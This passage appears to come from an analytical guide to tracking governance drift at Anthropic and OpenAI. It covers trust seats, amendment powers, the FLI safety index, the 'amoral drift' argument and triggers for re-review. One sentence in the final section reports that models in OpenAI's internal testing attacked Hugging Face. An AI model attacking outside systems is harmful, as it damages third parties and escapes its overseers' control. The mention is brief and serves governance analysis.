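Two careful people could accept Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus and still disagree about how to judge the change in the power to amend. One might see drift towards founders and managers, because the people the trust supervises can now end its supervision. The other might see no drift away from the mission holder, because stockholders could already overrule the trust in 2023 and the founders took that power from investors.

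Both coders conclude that the trust gained seats. The first also concludes that managers can now take away its powers more easily, while the second concludes that it lost nothing. This difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to rely on the trust, but it would move the first of the two scores above by only one point, from +2 to +1.

The first coder has the better case, because the new rule could change who wins a serious dispute between the trust and the managers. But the mark depends on the required majority and notice period. Until someone quotes the clause, the entry should say "inferred", and the conclusion should give both versions.

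Other disagreements do not change the judgement. If the trust did not elect Chris Liddell, it had chosen two of the six directors at the last reliable count instead of three. Either number is an increase from 2023, when it had chosen none.

### Five errors and their signs

Board growth can look like a shift in control. Sam Altman's share of the OpenAI nonprofit's board fell from 11% to 9% between 2025 and 2026, although he was the only employee on it at both dates. A percentage that changes while the number of people behind it stays the same is a sign of this error. Changes made to comply with the law can also be mistaken for drift. Every company on Nasdaq needs an independent audit committee, so Anthropic's is not evidence of drift in either direction. If the same change happens at companies with no mission to drift from, the law probably explains it.

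The reverse error is to conclude that nothing has changed because the same people hold the same seats. The nonprofit's own directors filled OpenAI Group's first board, for example, but they worked under new rules. Yasmin Razavi may still hold her seat at Anthropic, but the founders now mostly decide who fills it. The coder should therefore compare the old and new charters even when the board members are the same.

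**Reputation is easy to mistake for independence.** Independence depends on who can remove a person and what that person gains from the lab. Ben Bernanke's time running the Federal Reserve and Paul Christiano's public doubts about OpenAI's safety practices are good reasons to expect them to speak up, but they don't show whether either man is independent. A coder can check whether an entry records more than reputation by deleting the person's name and career from it and seeing whether anything remains.

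A coder who already knows the outcome can pick a starting date that produces the preferred answer. Anthropic's trust lost its board majority if the count starts on 14 April 2026, going from four of seven directors to three of six by October, but it gained three directors if the count starts in November 2023, when it had none. Moving each date back and forward by one board change will expose this problem. A sound conclusion should stay the same or come with an explanation of why it changed.

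The record often omits founder control because it belongs to neither investors nor the mission holder. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports Tallarita's first lesson from the OpenAI crisis, that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". At Anthropic the founders are also senior executives, so a share that protects them from investors also strengthens managers. Warning signs that an assessment has missed founder control include a sentence that calls a company "insulated" without saying from whom, or a table that lists the founders' votes under the mission because the founders describe themselves as its stewards.

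### What the published ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts did the grading, though not every expert graded every area. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B and OpenAI a C.

The table would put OpenAI's mission holder ahead on formal power, so it seems to disagree with the index. Much of the difference arises because three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing and only one concerns a company's legal structure. Google DeepMind, which the index records only as a for-profit company that is part of Google, received a C−, one step below OpenAI. A grade that mostly measured a mission holder's power could hardly place the two companies so close together.

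The index is also slow to pick up changes in control. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 but reused its description of Anthropic's structure from the summer of 2025. That description lists five trustees, but the trust had three by the June cutoff. It also describes the trust as still moving towards a majority, when the trust had already gained one and lost it.

Whistleblowing still matters for oversight, because a board can't act on problems that nobody reports. The index averages each company's scores on 29 questions about its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's average of 5.7 out of ten is close to OpenAI's 5.4, but their scores on individual questions differ much more. OpenAI scored ten on whether staff have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee, and Anthropic scored zero. The Future of Life Institute gives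 zero when it finds no information, so Anthropic may have an undisclosed channel. An analyst studying drift should look at that question before the average.

*The OpenAI Files* (2025), compiled by the watchdog groups The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, collects documented concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, its leaders' honesty, its safety practices and its directors' conflicts of interest, but doesn't rate the company. It gives more reason for concern about Altman's place on the board than the table does, because the table counts him as one employee among eleven directors and has no row for candour. It covers only one company and appeared before the restructuring closed, so it can't be used to compare the labs or track the new structure. It works best as a source of leads for the table's board and use rows.

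### The argument about amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way the threat of takeover pushes public companies into harmful but profitable strategies. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent some harm, and a bidder who plans to cause it offers her a gain of $50 on her shares. If her shares have one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, she feels responsible for only ten cents' worth of the harm, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. Boards that want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder arrives. Hart and Zingales suggested remedies such as shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, which resemble the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

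The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that such remedies guard against the wrong people at AI labs. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with a large claim on future profits. They want growth as much as any investor, and they can cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two share sales by its staff, so many employees had a fortune at stake. In November 2023 the employees and Microsoft defeated a board that no shareholder could remove.

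The chapter would count that episode as drift, while the table shows no change in rights and records the failed dismissal only as a use of power. The chapter's reading is more accurate here, because a right that its holder cannot exercise gives less control than it appears to. The chapter also predicts drift at Anthropic, even though the trust gained seats. Its account of motives is weaker, because it is admittedly speculative about what happened at OpenAI, and employees may have backed Altman for reasons other than money.

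Anthropic's listing changes the argument in two ways. First, if employees now have a formal say in overruling the trust, superstakeholders have gained a legal version of the power they used at OpenAI. Second, Anthropic now has public shareholders, although the founders' votes limit their power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* assumed that the labs would stay private and called the threat from traditional shareholders virtually nonexistent.

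The chapter also proposes safeguards that would not appear in a table of control rights. A lab could pay staff in shares whose number depends on its safety record, as judged by an outside body such as Anthropic's trust, or borrow money on terms that give lenders shares if it abandons its mission. But a researcher's shares might vest years before a harm appears, and few investors may want to make such loans. An analyst who finds either arrangement at a lab should record it beside the four powers.

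Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard reject the assumption that a strong mission holder is good for the mission. In their abstract, posted on LexBlog, they describe the people who control OpenAI and Anthropic for the mission's sake as self-appointed "mission guardians". They name Ben & Jerry's as the only precedent and say its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. The record at Ben & Jerry's is more mixed. The former directors credit the board with about two decades of useful work, and the owner helped bring about its end. But the objection is a good reason to keep the direction marks free of praise, since Fried and Reiter would agree that Anthropic's trust gained seats but would regard the gain as a risk.

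### When to repeat the exercise

Most months change nothing, so a yearly review is enough unless one of these events happens first:

- The lab amends its charter or bylaws. The OpenAI Foundation's 21-day notice of major changes goes to the attorneys general, not the public, so an outsider should order the current charter from Delaware a few times a year.
- The lab creates a share class, or a large block of non-voting shares becomes voting shares.
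- A seat that the mission holder controls stays empty for three months. Anthropic's trust elected Vas Narasimhan two months after Liddell joined, so three months is a fair allowance. The seat Jay Kreps left reached that limit on 22 August 2026.
- One of Anthropic's seven founders stops being involved, since the founders' share disappears once most of them have.
- Someone moves between the supervising body and the lab's management, in either direction.
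- The lab has a serious safety incident, or the mission holder publicly refuses something.

A change to a lab's internal safety rules should also count, even though it doesn't shift voting power. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points out that it largely covers models released outside the company, while the older framework also covers internal use. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. A reviewer should check which document staff now follow when they decide what to report to the Safety and Security Committee.

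OpenAI's listing, which press reports expect in 2027 or sooner, will need a full new column in the table. The first things to check are whether the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contractual approval right survive.

A transfer of the mission holder's shares is easier to overlook. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, but has not said whether the stock for its own 5% would be newly issued or come from existing holders such as the Foundation. If the Foundation supplied all of it, its stake would fall from 26% to 21%. Stockholders would then need about 84% of the other votes to remove a director the Foundation supports, instead of about 90%. Issuing new shares instead would hardly change the 90% figure. This assumes one vote per share, including the government's.

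Newly published documents differ from other triggers because they can change entries for past dates. If Anthropic releases its trust agreement, the 2023 rule for overruling the trust may turn out to be stricter or looser than outsiders assumed. The coder should correct the old column but keep the original entry and its date, so that later readers can tell a change in the lab from a change in what outsiders knew.
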